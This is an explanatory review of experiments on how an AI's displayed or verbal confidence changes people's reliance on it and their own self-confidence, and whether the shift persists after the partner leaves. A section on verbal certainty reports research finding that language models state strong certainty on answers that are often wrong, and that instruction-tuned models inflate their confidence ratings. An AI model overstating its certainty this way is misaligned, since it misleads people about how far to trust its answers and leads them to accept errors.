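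Displaying an AI's confidence helps people only if that confidence is informative. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, gave 135 people distorted photographs to classify, with help from one of three AIs. One AI was less accurate than people, one about as accurate and one more accurate. Half the participants saw only the AI's top choice, and the rest saw shades of green that showed its confidence in each option. Displaying confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the most accurate AI and lowered them by 23% with the least accurate.

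With the worst AI, the display also raised people's odds of switching their answer by 56%. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that this AI's confidence misled people because it was the most poorly calibrated of the three, but this AI was also the least accurate, and the experiment couldn't separate the two explanations. People pressed one of three buttons to show their confidence in each classification, but the published results cover their accuracy and how often they switched.

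#### Advice without a displayed confidence level

Confidence in a final answer is harder to assess when the answer is generated text, because a plan or an essay is not simply right or wrong. In their planning experiment, Colombatto and colleagues found only weak evidence that advice from GPT-4 raises people's confidence in themselves.

The researchers had removed one key step from each of the AI's plans. Participants who relied more on the AI's text wrote more detailed plans and were afterwards more confident in both the AI and themselves, but they often didn't notice the missing step. Their final confidence seems to have risen without a matching gain in quality. However, participants chose how much to rely on the text, so those who relied on it heavily may have differed from the others to begin with. In a companion experiment, 200 people could choose whether to see the advice, and those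 who asked for it had started with less confidence in themselves.

#### An AI's number or an expert's

Wunderlich, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?*, tested whether it matters who people think the adviser is. Shortly before the 2024 Olympic Games, 273 people estimated the chance that a team would win a match in football, handball or field hockey, and rated how sure they were on a six-point scale. For some matches they first saw a probability labelled as an AI's or a human expert's. The researchers had calculated all these probabilities themselves and set them somewhat above or below a realistic value.

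The higher and lower probabilities were about 15 points apart, and participants' estimates moved by 4.75 points, or roughly a third of the difference. Even participants who said neither source had helped them moved by 2.7 points. Whether the number was labelled as coming from an AI made no significant difference to how far estimates moved, but participants rated themselves 0.1 points surer when they thought it came from an AI than when they thought it came from the other source. They were also surer with a number from either source than without one. The label's effect on how sure they felt came almost entirely from field hockey, where it was 0.29 points, and was close to zero in the other two sports.

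Whether the displayed probability of a win was high or low had almost no effect on how sure people felt (0.02 points). This is not evidence against convergence, because a higher probability of a win does not mean that the AI is more confident. A 10% chance of winning is as definite a prediction as a 90% chance. People also saw the number before making their own estimates, so the experiment cannot measure how seeing it changed their initial confidence.

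#### High and low certainty

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, varied the AI's certainty more directly. They asked 208 people to assess eight factual claims with the help of a language model, which labelled each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. The certainty was above 50% for half the claims and below 50% for the other half, and the model was right about half the claims in each group. Participants could read the two documents the model had based its verdict on. They then chose to use the AI's prediction or do more research, and rated their confidence in that choice from 1 to 7.

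People's confidence in their final answer averaged about 5.9 when the AI's certainty was high and between 5.5 and 5.7 when it was low, depending on the kind of explanation. The difference is statistically significant (*p* < 0.001) but only a quarter of a point. The AI's certainty had a larger effect on whether people used its predictions. They used 63% of the high-certainty predictions and 47% of the low-certainty ones.

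Two features of the design make the small change in confidence hard to interpret. Each claim had a fixed level of certainty, so the claims on which the model was more certain may also have been easier for people to judge. Participants could also decide to do more research instead of giving an answer, and they rated their confidence in that decision. If an AI calls a claim false with 31% certainty, a person can reasonably be very sure that the claim needs more research, and her high rating would then reflect her doubt about the AI. Warren and colleagues gave participants documents that were better information than the AI's certainty, and participants reported using the documents in 68% of their decisions and the AI's certainty in 31%.

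#### Different ways of showing the same uncertainty

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* kept the AI's answers the same and changed how the interface displayed the AI's uncertainty. The 192 participants answered eight difficult medical questions after reading GPT-4o-mini's response to each. One group saw no information about uncertainty, a second saw one uncertainty score for the whole response, a third saw a score for each step of the argument, and a fourth saw the uncertain words highlighted. Participants rated their confidence in their own answers from 1 to 5 after reading the AI's response, so the ratings measure final confidence.

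Average confidence in the final answer was 4.25 with no display of the AI's uncertainty. It was significantly lower with a single score (4.09) and with a score for each step (3.96). Highlighting words to show uncertainty did not significantly change confidence (4.16), but people agreed with the AI more often (73% of the time compared with 67%).

Accuracy ranged from 62% to 66% and didn't differ significantly between the groups. We can't tell whether the lower ratings were better calibrated, because a 4 on a five-point scale doesn't correspond to any particular probability. Calibration had plenty of room to improve without a display, though. People in that group were about 30 percentage points less accurate on questions the AI got wrong than on those it got right, but their confidence dropped only from 4.48 to 4.08.

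People's ratings of the AI's answers did not differ significantly between the groups either. The displays reduced people's confidence in their own final answers without clearly reducing their confidence in the AI. One possible reason is that people checked less and so had less reason to be sure. Those who saw a score for each step followed links in 32% of cases, compared with 56% in the group without a display. This can't be the whole explanation, because the single score lowered confidence without significantly reducing checks.

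### When an AI puts its certainty into words

Chatbot users often see an AI's confidence in words rather than as a percentage. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) examined how well this wording matches the AI's accuracy. They prompted three models from 2024 to answer multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and to include a phrase expressing their level of certainty. Human raters sorted GPT-4o's phrases into weak, moderate and strong certainty, and classifiers trained on those ratings sorted the phrases from the other two models.

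Answers containing strong phrases, such as "I am 100% sure it is", were often wrong. Their error rate was 15% for GPT-4o, 39% for Llama 3.1 70B and 49% for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. For GPT-4o, the rate ranged from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin.

These figures depend partly on how good each model is at answering questions, so it also helps to compare strong and weak wording from the same model. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when its wording was strong. The Llama models were about equally accurate whatever wording they used, so a reader could learn almost nothing from the wording about which answers to trust, even by discounting all the strong claims by the same amount.

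Confidence scores have similar problems. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 openly available models to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 10. On classification tasks, the researchers compared these ratings with the probability that each model assigned internally to its answer. The correlation between the two across individual questions averaged only 0.135.

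The internal probabilities can be wrong too, so Zhang and colleagues also compared the ratings with actual accuracy. Models given extra training to follow instructions, as chatbots are, had an average calibration error of 0.29, compared with 0.19 for base models, which lack this training. Some models gave nearly every answer an 8 or a 10. Prompts that expressed an attitude toward the model, such as approval or criticism, could inflate its ratings without bringing them closer to its internal probabilities. Neither of these papers tested the leading models of 2026, which may do better.

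#### How people respond to overstated certainty

Rathi and colleagues showed bilingual participants difficult geography questions with the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...". Participants then chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer. In every language, they relied on strongly worded replies often enough to run a high risk of accepting wrong answers. GPT-4o hedged more often in Japanese than in English, but participants were also more willing to rely on hedged replies in Japanese, so the extra hedging gave them less protection.

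Rathi and colleagues cite earlier research that found people relied even more on answers with no expression of certainty than on strongly worded ones. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* reports Kim and colleagues' finding that "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement that there was some uncertainty did.

The benchmark shows how taking such claims at face value would affect people's final confidence. Suppose again that a woman is right 64% of the time and the AI 80%, with independent errors, but the AI's wording leads her to believe that it is right 95% of the time. She would be 97% confident after agreement and 91% confident after disagreement, when the correct figures are 88% and 69%. Her mean final confidence would be about 95%, although she would be right only 80% of the time. Because she combines the two sources correctly, this gap of about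 15 points comes entirely from her overestimate of the AI's accuracy.

Whether a small gap between people's final confidence and the AI's confidence is a good sign depends on how closely the AI's confidence matches its accuracy. In the income study, the AI's average confidence was almost equal to its accuracy, so participants who accepted its answers and matched its confidence were about as confident as they should have been. If the AI had overstated its certainty, the same small gap would mean that they were overconfident.

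#### Convergence toward verbal certainty

None of these experiments shows that people's self-confidence moves toward the certainty an AI expresses in words. Rathi and colleagues measured whether people relied on an answer, but people may rely on an AI because they think it knows more than they do, without changing how they rate their own unaided answers. Li and colleagues tested only AI confidence given as percentages.

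Some evidence comes from pairs of people. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which partners discussed their decisions, and the levels of confidence they expressed in speech became more similar. Most pairs also settled on a shared set of expressions. These participants were talking to another person, who could adapt to them in return.

To test for the same effect with an AI, researchers could randomly assign people to an AI that introduces the same answers with either "It's definitely" or "I think it's", then compare the two groups' average self-confidence on later questions. They couldn't calculate a gap as in the income study, because "I think it's" has no fixed percentage and speakers of different languages interpret hedges differently.

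## Whether the shift lasts when the partner is gone

A shift in self-confidence can do more harm if it lasts after the AI is gone, because people move between assisted and unassisted work. Someone who became surer of her own answers while working with a confident AI may later skip a check she would have made before. The risk depends on carry-over, the part of the shift that remains on later items done without the AI. In the income study, about 70% of the change in the average gap remained when participants worked alone again, but some of that may have been a general rise in confidence.

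### What would count as carry-over

To test whether a shift in confidence lasts, researchers need to have people work alone after the partner leaves. In *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence*, 27 people across two studies judged the direction of moving dots, first for 200 trials alone and then for 400 or 800 with a partner. The researchers implied that the partner was another participant in a neighbouring room. Because the solo trials came first, researchers can use them to compare confidence with and without a partner, but not to tell whether a shift lasts.

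The items in the solo phase also have to be new. *The Social Transmission of Overconfidence* (Cheng, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Paese and Kinnaly (1993) that shows why. Participants took a knowledge test and rated their certainty about each answer. They then received an invented peer's answers and certainty ratings, and retook the test with the peer's answers in front of them. Those whose peer was highly certain but inaccurate became more overconfident than the other participants. However, participants readily copied the peer's answers, so their second ratings may have expressed confidence in the peer rather than in themselves.

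Even with new items, a before-and-after comparison can mislead. Suppose practice alone raises everyone's confidence by 3 points. One group works with a confident partner and gains 5 points, while another works with an unsure partner and gains 1. If partners were assigned at random, the 4-point difference shows that the partner's confidence mattered. But comparing the second group only with its own starting level makes it look as if the unsure partner raised people's confidence slightly. A third group that works alone throughout and gains 3 points would show that the confident partner added 2 points and the unsure one took 2 away.

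The two partners should also give the same answers, so that they differ only in confidence. Random assignment to a confident or an unsure partner matters most, but neither the income study nor the planning experiment by Colombatto and colleagues used it.

### Confident and unsure partners

Andreassen, Frith and Yon (2026) varied the partner's confidence in a series of experiments published in *Current Biology*. According to a press release from Yon's university, Birkbeck, University of London (*Confidence is contagious, scientists find*), more than 200 people made difficult perceptual judgements and rated their confidence in each one, sometimes alone and sometimes alongside a partner. Participants believed the partner was another person, but an algorithm generated its confidence ratings, which were either consistently high or consistently low.

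People with a confident partner became more confident in their own judgements, and people with an unsure partner became less confident. The difference persisted when they went back to working alone.

A general rise in confidence or regression to the mean could explain the income study's result, but neither can explain this difference, because neither depends on the partner's confidence. The experiments by Andreassen and colleagues are therefore better evidence that a partner's level of confidence can change a person's own, although their participants thought they were dealing with a human.

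It is less clear how long the change lasts. Science Focus' *A seriously weird study just proved confidence is contagious* describes a repeated cycle in which participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving and rated their confidence, first alone, then with the partner, who also shared a rating, and then alone again. The repetition let them learn how confident the partner tended to be, but it also meant that they never went long between working with the partner and judging alone. People who expect the partner back soon may also have little reason to return to their old use of the confidence scale. A shift that survives these short breaks counts as carry-over in the sense used here, but it might still fade within minutes once the partner is gone for good.

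The researchers caution that they don't yet know how long such changes last, or whether they last long enough to shape the norms of a whole culture. But the press release suggests that the findings may help explain why financial traders seem more confident than other people and politicians sound more certain than scientists. Yon adds that people could reshape their own confidence by choosing whom they spend time with. These hypotheses are reasonable, but they require the effect to last for months and to extend from one task to a person's general outlook. Science Focus points out that the experiment measured confidence in a specific perceptual task and did not follow people over the longer term.

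### How learned confidence could outlast the partner

Andreassen and colleagues used computational modelling to explain the effect. They propose that people learn how confident they should feel from their own performance and from the confidence that others express. Birkbeck, University of London describes this idea only in words. A simple learning rule can illustrate how such learning could produce carry-over, but it is not the researchers' own model.

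Let *E* be the confidence a person expects to feel on a typical item. A clear item takes her rating above *E* and a murky one takes it below, so *E* determines her average rating. After each item she has some impression of how well she is doing, either from feedback or from how the task feels. Call the level of confidence that this impression supports *s*. She also sees the partner's confidence, *c*. She then moves *E* a small part of the way toward each:

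new *E* = *E* + *β*(*s* − *E*) + *α*(*c* − *E*)

Here *β* is the weight she gives to her own performance, and *α* is the weight she gives to the partner's confidence. When she works alone, the last term drops out.

Suppose *s* is 70%, she starts at that level, and both weights are 0.04. The table shows her confidence over 40 items with a partner and then 40 alone, both for a partner who always states 90% and for one who always states 50%.

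| Point in the session | Partner at 90% | Partner at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Before meeting the partner | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| After 40 items with the partner | 79.6% | 60.4% |
| After 10 more items alone | 76.4% | 63.6% |
| After 40 more items alone | 71.9% | 68.1% |

Her expected confidence stays high after the confident partner leaves because each solo item moves it only 4% of the way back toward the level her own performance supports.

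Averages over a whole stage can hide how much the shift fades. With the partner at 90%, her average rating is 77.0% over the 40 shared items, a shift of 7 points, and 74.9% over the 40 solo items, a shift of nearly 5 points. A researcher comparing the two averages would conclude that about 70% of the shift remained, close to the share found in the income study. But by the end of the solo stage, only about a fifth of the shift she had when the partner left remains. Li and colleagues plotted a running average of the gap across all 120 decisions, but their statistical tests compare whole stages. Testing the last ten solo profiles against the first ten would better show whether the shift was fading.

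Under the same rule, if feedback on the right answer makes her give more weight to her own performance, the partner shifts her confidence less and she returns to her old level sooner. Raising *β* from 0.04 to 0.08 reduces her average shift from 7 points to about 5 during the shared items, and from nearly 5 points to 2 afterwards. The feedback results in the income study fit this pattern, but they would also fit a general rise in confidence.

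Finally, under this rule only solo practice removes the shift. Someone who put the task aside for a week would come back with the shift intact, and someone who learned nothing from her own performance would keep it indefinitely. People probably do forget a partner's confidence to some extent, so the shift would also fade with time. Researchers could separate the effects of forgetting and practice by varying both the delay and the number of solo items.

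### An adjustment that made sense in a pair

It can be useful for two people's confidence to converge while they work together. Pescetelli and Yeung (2022), in *Benefits of spontaneous confidence alignment between dyad members*, found that partners' average confidence moved closer together when they interacted with each other's opinions. This measurably affected the group's performance and its individual members' accuracy after they exchanged information.

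Pescetelli and Yeung distinguish *trait confidence*, which depends on the person and not the task, from *state confidence*, which varies with the item. They suggest that alignment reduces differences in trait confidence, so ratings mostly reflect the item.

Two colleagues, a woman and a man, might each be right 70% of the time and settle disagreements by going with whoever is surer. Her confidence ratings average 90% and his average 60%. On one question, she is less sure than usual, at 85%, and he is surer than usual, at 75%. Her answer wins, although his is more likely to be right, judging by their usual ratings. If each had shifted their ratings 15 points toward the other's average, both would average 75%. On this question she would have said 70% and he 90%, so his answer would have won.

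Once partners separate, they no longer need to coordinate, so a lasting change in confidence helps only if the new level happens to fit a person's accuracy better than the old one did. This makes a lasting change harder to explain as deliberate communication, since people who were merely translating their confidence for a partner could stop when the partner left. The benefit of matching confidence also depends on a partner whose ratings are worth comparing with one's own. If an AI's confidence is fixed in advance, the person has to do all of the adjusting, and she takes on the AI's trait confidence whether or not it suits her.

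### Persistence over days and across tasks

Cheng and colleagues provide evidence that a related effect can last much longer. They ran six studies, some correlational and some experimental, on whether people pick up overconfidence from others. People randomly assigned to work in pairs in the laboratory came to resemble each other in how much they overrated their own rank. A controlled experiment also showed that observing overconfident peers made people more overconfident.

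The effect was still present days after people were first exposed to an overconfident peer, and it extended to other kinds of task. It also spread from one person to a second, and then to a third who had not met the first. Participants did not report being aware of the effect.

Results from Cheng and colleagues support transmission, in which a self-assured peer makes others more confident. They also tested the opposite prediction, that such a peer would make others less sure of themselves. This would follow if confidence worked like dominance complementarity, psychologists' finding that people often respond to assertive behaviour by becoming more deferential.

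However, Cheng and colleagues measured *overplacement*, which means exaggerating how well one does compared with others, rather than self-confidence as defined here. Overplacement is one kind of overconfidence, along with overestimating one's own performance and being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate. A student who believes she came top of the class when she came tenth is overplacing herself, even if she has a good idea of how many questions she got right. Two people can also be equally confident in their answers to a hard question, say 60%, while one thinks she is among the best at the task and the other thinks he is average.

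The researchers avoided asking for the probability that a single answer was right, because such ratings mix overestimation with excessive certainty. Someone who rates every answer at 90% and gets 70% right has both overestimated her score and been too sure of each answer, and the ratings alone can't separate the two errors. However, a decision about whether to override an AI depends on the person's confidence in a single answer. Her belief about her rank probably influences that confidence, since a person who thinks she is better than most has some reason to trust her answers. But separate evidence is needed to show that a lasting change in perceived rank leads to a lasting change in confidence in individual answers.

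Another gap concerns underconfidence. Cheng and colleagues expect people to pick it up in the same way as overconfidence, but they focused on overly positive beliefs because these more often lead to harmful decisions. The evidence that an unsure partner can leave people less sure of themselves therefore comes from Andreassen and colleagues, who studied a much shorter period.

### Carrying over a partner's answers

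People who have worked with a partner may also keep some of the partner's opinions about the task. This differs from keeping the partner's level of confidence, although it can change their own confidence too.

In one experiment in *Prolonged visual perceptual changes induced by short-term dyadic training*, participants trained with feedback from peers that was biased in one direction. Afterwards, the point at which they were equally likely to give either of two answers had moved by an average of 9.8 degrees. According to standard learning theory, right-or-wrong feedback with the same bias should have moved it by 15 degrees. People were more likely to go along with their peers when they were less confident in their own decisions.

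Moving a person's dividing line affects their confidence because people are usually surer about items far from the line. Suppose the line moves from 0 to 10 degrees. An item at 20 degrees is now 10 degrees from the line instead of 20, so it feels harder. An item at −20 degrees is now 30 degrees away instead of 20, so it feels easier. If the items are spread evenly on both sides, the two effects roughly cancel out. If most lie on one side, average confidence will rise or fall even though nobody has adopted the partner's confidence.

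Something similar could have happened in the income study. Participants may have learned from the AI's predictions, including the wrong ones, to rely on certain details, such as marital status or years of education. Having a new rule of thumb to apply would make them feel surer in the third stage. The stable accuracy shows that participants didn't pick up many habits that clearly helped or hurt overall, but they could still have picked up habits that corrected some answers and spoiled about as many others.

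To distinguish learning the AI's answers from carrying over its confidence, researchers could run the model on the profiles that participants judged alone, without showing them its predictions. If people who had worked with the AI matched these predictions more often than people who had never seen it, they would have learned some of its answers, perhaps including its mistakes. If they matched no more often but their confidence had still moved toward the AI's level, carry-over of confidence would be the more likely explanation.

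### Whether an AI would have the same effect

The partner in the experiments by Andreassen and colleagues was a computer program. Participants changed their confidence in response to its ratings, so the effect doesn't require a real person with a voice, a face or feelings of certainty. But participants may still need to believe that their partner is a real person.

Cheng and colleagues found that people picked up overconfidence only from members of their own group. They interpret this as selective learning, in which people copy those they have most reason to resemble. If people regard an AI as an outsider, the same selectivity could keep them from picking up its confidence. But they may instead treat it as a source of expertise, to which group membership doesn't apply. The finding also concerns perceived rank rather than confidence in single answers. The income study is weak evidence that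 people's confidence in single answers can move toward that of a partner they know is a machine.

PsyPost's *Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence* describes an experiment in which participants felt less confident in their decisions and changed their answers more often when they thought they were interacting with a machine, although they performed just as well. An experiment that compares people who worked with an AI to people who worked alone could therefore mix the effect of the AI's stated confidence with the effect of knowing that it is an AI. Comparing a confident AI with an unsure one avoids this problem, because everyone has the same kind of partner.

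The income study also tested persistence over minutes rather than days. The solo stage came straight after the stage with the AI, and its 40 profiles would have taken perhaps ten minutes, since the researchers expected the whole session of 120 to take 30. Cheng and colleagues found longer persistence, but they studied human peers and used a different measure, so we can't assume the effect in the income study would last as long.

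Some uses that Li and colleagues propose for convergence require a longer-lasting effect. For example, they suggest that patients whose mental disorders involve too much or too little confidence might work with an AI agent whose confidence errs in the opposite direction. This would help little if the effect wore off in ten minutes, since patients make most of their decisions without the agent.

Repeating the experiment by Andreassen and colleagues with one change would help settle the question. Researchers could keep the same program and its high or low ratings, but tell a randomly chosen half of the participants that their partner is a program. If the gap between the confident-partner and unsure-partner groups was about as large in both halves, the findings on supposedly human partners would apply to AI on that task. A second solo session a week later, with new items, would show how much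 of the gap remained.

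## Why confidence shifts: information, strategy and imitation

People may move their stated confidence toward a partner's for several reasons, some of which involve no change in how sure they privately feel. Suppose a man who used to rate his answers at 70% works with a confident partner and starts rating them at 80%. He may feel surer, or he may feel no surer and say 80% because his partner's answers, rated at 90%, kept being chosen over his. If he feels surer, he will probably check his answers less. If he has only changed the number he reports, he has no reason to check them any less than before. The explanation also affects how far findings about human partners apply to AI, since people may not care about fitting in with a program or sharing influence with it.

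### Four explanations

A partner's confidence can be a clue to how hard the task is. A woman who judges clouds of dots without feedback has little idea whether she is getting 60% or 90% of them right. If a partner of similar ability keeps reporting 90%, the task may be easier than she thought, and she has some reason to trust her own answers more. Psychologists call this informational influence. If her uncertainties follow bell curves, her best new estimate of her own accuracy is

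new estimate = *m* + *w*(*c* − *m*), where *w* = *V* / (*V* + *U*)

Here *m* is her old estimate, *c* is the partner's average confidence, and *V* is the variance of her uncertainty about her own accuracy. *U* is the variance of the difference between the partner's average confidence and her accuracy, so when *U* is small, the partner's confidence is a good guide to her accuracy.

For example, say she estimates her accuracy at 70%, with a standard deviation of 8 points, and a partner's 90% confidence is an equally rough guide. Then *w* is one half, and she should move to 80%. If she also got feedback on 100 items and had 70 of them right, the standard deviation of her own estimate would fall to about 4 points. *w* would then fall to 0.2, and she should move only to 74%.

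People may also adjust the confidence they report to gain or share influence. If a pair always uses the more confident person's answer, someone who never reports more than 70% will never decide the answer with a partner who never reports less than 80%. The first person can report higher confidence to gain influence without feeling any surer. This is a form of normative influence, in which people adapt what they express to a social rule or to other people's expectations.

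People may imitate a partner's confidence ratings without trying to, just as they pick up each other's words and rhythms in conversation. They may also copy how the partner uses the scale. Few people know what 75% certainty feels like, so they can learn from the partner's ratings which number to attach to which feeling.

| Explanation | Private confidence | Effect of feedback | Effect of letting the surer answer decide | After the partner leaves |
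|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clue to difficulty | Changes | Smaller shift | None | Shift lasts until the person learns more about her own accuracy |
| Influence | Stays the same | Little | Larger shift | Shift ends |
| Imitation | Stays the same | Little | None | Shift fades |
| Use of the scale | Stays the same | Smaller shift, if it shows which numbers fit | None | Shift lasts until something corrects the numbers |

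These are simplified predictions, and several of the causes can operate at once.

### Private and stated confidence

Friedemann, Bang and Yeung (2025), in *Normative and Informational Confidence Matching*, tried to distinguish changes in people's private confidence from changes in the confidence they report, using two online experiments with 29 and 59 participants. A program generated the partners' answers, but participants believed their partners were earlier participants who had done about as well as they had during practice. The results therefore concern partners whom people took to be human.

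In one task, participants briefly saw two boxes of dots, chose the one they thought had more, and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. Friedemann and colleagues adjusted the difficulty so that each person was right on about 72% of trials in practice. Each person then worked with two partners in random order. Both partners were right about 80% of the time, but one's confidence averaged about 67% and the other's about 92%.

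On most trials, participants saw the partner's answer and confidence after giving their own. On the rest, they could instead look at an easier version of the same image before giving a final answer, with no penalty except the extra time. They didn't know which kind of trial was coming when they rated their confidence, so the ratings measure self-confidence as defined here.

The researchers used declining a second look as a proxy for private confidence, because someone who feels sure has less reason to look again. Participants did look again more often after wrong answers (about 45% of the time) than after right ones (about 36%). But the proxy is rough, since some people asked for a second look on 1% of these trials and others on 99%, so the choice must depend on much more than confidence.

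Everyone completed two sessions on different days. In one, they got no feedback, and their pay depended on their accuracy and on how well their confidence matched it, so an insincere rating could cost them money. In the other, they got feedback on every trial, and whenever they saw the partner's answer, the answer given with more confidence became the pair's joint decision and determined the reward. Friedemann and colleagues expected private confidence to change mainly in the session without feedback.

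The table shows how much people's average self-confidence differed between the two partners, and whether people took more second looks when they worked with the unsure one.

| | 29 participants | 59 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Shift without feedback | 4.5 points | 5.7 points |
| Shift with feedback and a joint decision | 7.4 points | 7.5 points |
| More second looks with the unsure partner, without feedback | Yes (*p* = .09) | Yes (*p* = .10) |
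| More second looks with the unsure partner, with feedback and a joint decision | No, slightly fewer (*p* = .25) | No, slightly fewer (*p* = .41) |

The partners' average confidence differed by 25 points, so participants' own confidence moved by roughly a fifth of that distance without feedback and by 30% with feedback and a joint decision. These shifts are substantial, given that participants on average rated their right answers only about 5 points higher than their wrong ones. A general rise in confidence during the session can't explain these shifts, because the order of the partners was random.

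The shifts were larger when the more confident answer determined the decision, as one would expect if people were also competing for influence or sharing it, but the difference between the two settings was not significant in either experiment (*p* = .07 and .14).

#### Evidence from second looks

The evidence that private confidence changed is weaker. In the session without feedback, the partner had no significant effect on second looks in either experiment. But both effects went in the predicted direction, and a standard method of combining independent results gives a *p* of about .02, which makes a real effect more plausible than either result does alone.

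Friedemann and colleagues also tested whether the partner's effect on second looks differed between the two settings. For the first experiment they report F(1,28) = 4.8, *p* < .01, but that F value gives a *p* of about .04. The larger second experiment gave *p* = .08. The claim that feedback and a joint decision lead people to change only the confidence they express, and not the confidence they hold privately, therefore has less support than the reported *p* < .01 suggests.

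Comparing trials with the same confidence rating gives clearer results. When the more confident answer decided the outcome, people who reported, say, 75% were less likely to want a second look if they were working with the unsure partner than with the confident one. This difference was significant in both experiments. It suggests that people working with the unsure partner had lowered their reported confidence more than their private confidence. In the session without feedback, the researchers found no significant difference (*p* = .40 and .48), as expected if reported and private confidence had moved together.

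If people had imitated the partner or copied its use of the scale in the session without feedback, the same rating should have gone with different choices there too. That pattern didn't appear, which is only weak evidence against both explanations because a small sample can miss a modest effect. In the session with feedback, strategy, imitation and copying the scale would all produce the observed pattern, so the results don't show which of them explains it.

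The two sessions also differed in feedback, the joint decision and the reward for accurate confidence ratings. Feedback may have kept private confidence steady, while the joint decision gave people a reason to change their reports. To confirm this, researchers would need to test feedback and the joint decision each without the other.

#### What participants learned from the partner

The effect of session order offers some support for the idea that people use a partner's confidence as a clue to difficulty. In the first experiment, the predicted pattern was stronger among people who did the session without feedback first. Friedemann and colleagues suggest that the others had already learned from feedback how well they did at the task, so they learned less from the partner's confidence. In the second experiment, participants did a dot task in one session and a colour task in the other, and order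 had no such effect. If they are right, feedback can limit a partner's influence on the same task several days later.

Participants' opinions of their partners fit less well with the idea that a confident partner made the task seem easy. They noticed which partner was more confident, but without feedback they rated the two as about equally accurate (5.8 and 5.9 out of 10 in the first experiment, 6.0 and 6.1 in the second). If the confident partner had convinced them that the task was easy, they should also have thought this partner got more answers right. They may have been comparing the partner with other people rather than estimating how many answers were right, or they may have adjusted their own confidence without drawing any conclusion about the task.

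The partner's confidence had no detectable effect on participants' metacognitive sensitivity. AUROC2 averaged 0.66 with each partner in the first experiment and 0.67 with each in the second. The shift in confidence therefore resembles that of the man in the earlier example, who adds 15 points to every rating. Friedemann and colleagues report one AUROC2 for each partner in each experiment, without separating the two settings, so a change in only one setting could have gone unnoticed.

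### When matching helps a pair

Friedemann and colleagues build on an experiment by Bang and colleagues (2017), in which participants also worked with simulated partners and the more confident answer decided. They credit that experiment with showing that matching confidence is an effective way to maximise a pair's accuracy when both people have similar expertise. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* summarises the proposal that confidence matching is a heuristic pairs use to negotiate influence. Friedemann and colleagues interpret the 2017 findings as evidence of both strategy and imitation, because people adapted to the situation but also had a more general tendency to copy.

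Matching confidence levels can hurt a pair when one person is much better at the task. Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time on half the items and 80% on the other half, while a novice is right 70% of the time on half and 50% on the other half, and there is no relation between which items each finds easier. The pair goes with whoever is more confident. If both report these probabilities accurately, that is always the expert, and the pair is right 85% of the time. If they shift their ratings until both average 72.5%, the expert reports 77.5% or 67.5% and the novice 82.5% or 62.5%. The novice now decides every item in the half he finds easier, where he is right 70% of the time, and the pair's accuracy falls to 77.5%.

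People may match a partner's confidence anyway. Friedemann and colleagues cite evidence from Mahmoodi and colleagues of an "equality bias", a tendency for pairs to balance their influence. *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* describes matching as a good strategy when people are uncertain how reliable their partner is. That uncertainty is absent when an AI is clearly more accurate than the person.

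### Pupils, brain signals and a model

In *Interpersonal alignment*, Esmaily, Zabbah and colleagues (2023) looked for physical signs that a partner changes what people privately believe. They recorded the pupils and brain activity of 12 people in one study and 15 in another. As in Friedemann and colleagues' second setting, participants got feedback on every trial, the surer answer became the joint decision, and a program secretly played the partner.

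Participants were more confident and decided faster when they worked with a confident partner, but they were no more accurate. A change in how they reported their confidence can't easily explain the faster decisions on its own, because a person can give a higher rating without deciding sooner. Participants also can't have been copying their partner's speed, because the researchers drew the partners' response times at random from the same range.

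Participants' pupils were larger between trials when they worked with an unsure partner. Earlier research had linked larger pupils to uncertainty, so Esmaily and colleagues interpret this as evidence that participants privately felt less sure. They acknowledge that effort, surprise and arousal also affect the pupil. A participant's own answer also determines the joint decision more often when her partner is unsure, and this extra responsibility could raise arousal even if she feels just as sure of her answers.

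A peer reviewer raised similar doubts about the pupil data. Esmaily and colleagues responded by adding an analysis that linked pupil size to participants' own confidence when they worked alone, and by removing the implication that pupil size, brain activity and confidence were causally connected.

The brain recordings measured a signal that builds up near the top and back of the head while people gather evidence for a decision. It rose faster when participants had a confident partner, but the difference was significant only in the second study (*p* = .15 in the first). Esmaily and colleagues caution that their design can't show whether this signal contributes to the change in confidence.

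They also built a model of how a partner could have this effect. Two groups of simulated neurons, one for each answer, accumulate noisy evidence and suppress each other, and the model chooses the answer whose group reaches a threshold first. Its confidence is the average gap between the winning group's activity and the losing group's. The partner's confidence on the previous trial adds the same input to both groups. The winning group then reaches the threshold sooner and the gap widens, so the model decides faster and with more confidence. Its accuracy stays the same because the extra input does not favour either answer.

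This model fitted the data from the second study better than three alternatives, in which the partner's confidence lowered the threshold, shortened the delays outside the decision itself or amplified the evidence. When the researchers connected two copies of the model, the copies' confidence converged. This shows that the mechanism can produce matching but not that people use it, because the researchers had built in the influence of one copy on the other.

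If the model is right, a partner's confidence directly affects a person's decision, so the person can become more confident without learning anything about the task or concluding that the items are easy. This could explain why participants in the experiments by Friedemann and colleagues became more confident when working with a partner they didn't consider more accurate.

The two groups of researchers reach different conclusions about similar conditions. With feedback and a joint decision, private confidence seemed hardly to change when measured by second looks, but it did seem to change when measured by pupil size and response times. A second look is a choice with consequences, so it is closer to what matters when a person decides whether to trust her own answer. But it is a noisy measure, and the study of pupil size and response times had only 27 participants, too few to settle the question.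 Feedback may weaken the effect on private confidence without removing it.

### From human partners to machines

People may respond differently when they believe their partner is a machine. In an experiment mentioned in the previous section, this belief alone made people less confident. In *What the eyes, confidence, and partner's identity can tell about change of mind* (Sanchez, Tomei and colleagues, 2024), 14 people judged which of two patches of dots moved closer to the vertical and said whether they were sure. They then saw an answer attributed to either a human or a machine-learning algorithm and could change their own. A program generated both partners' answers with the same accuracy.

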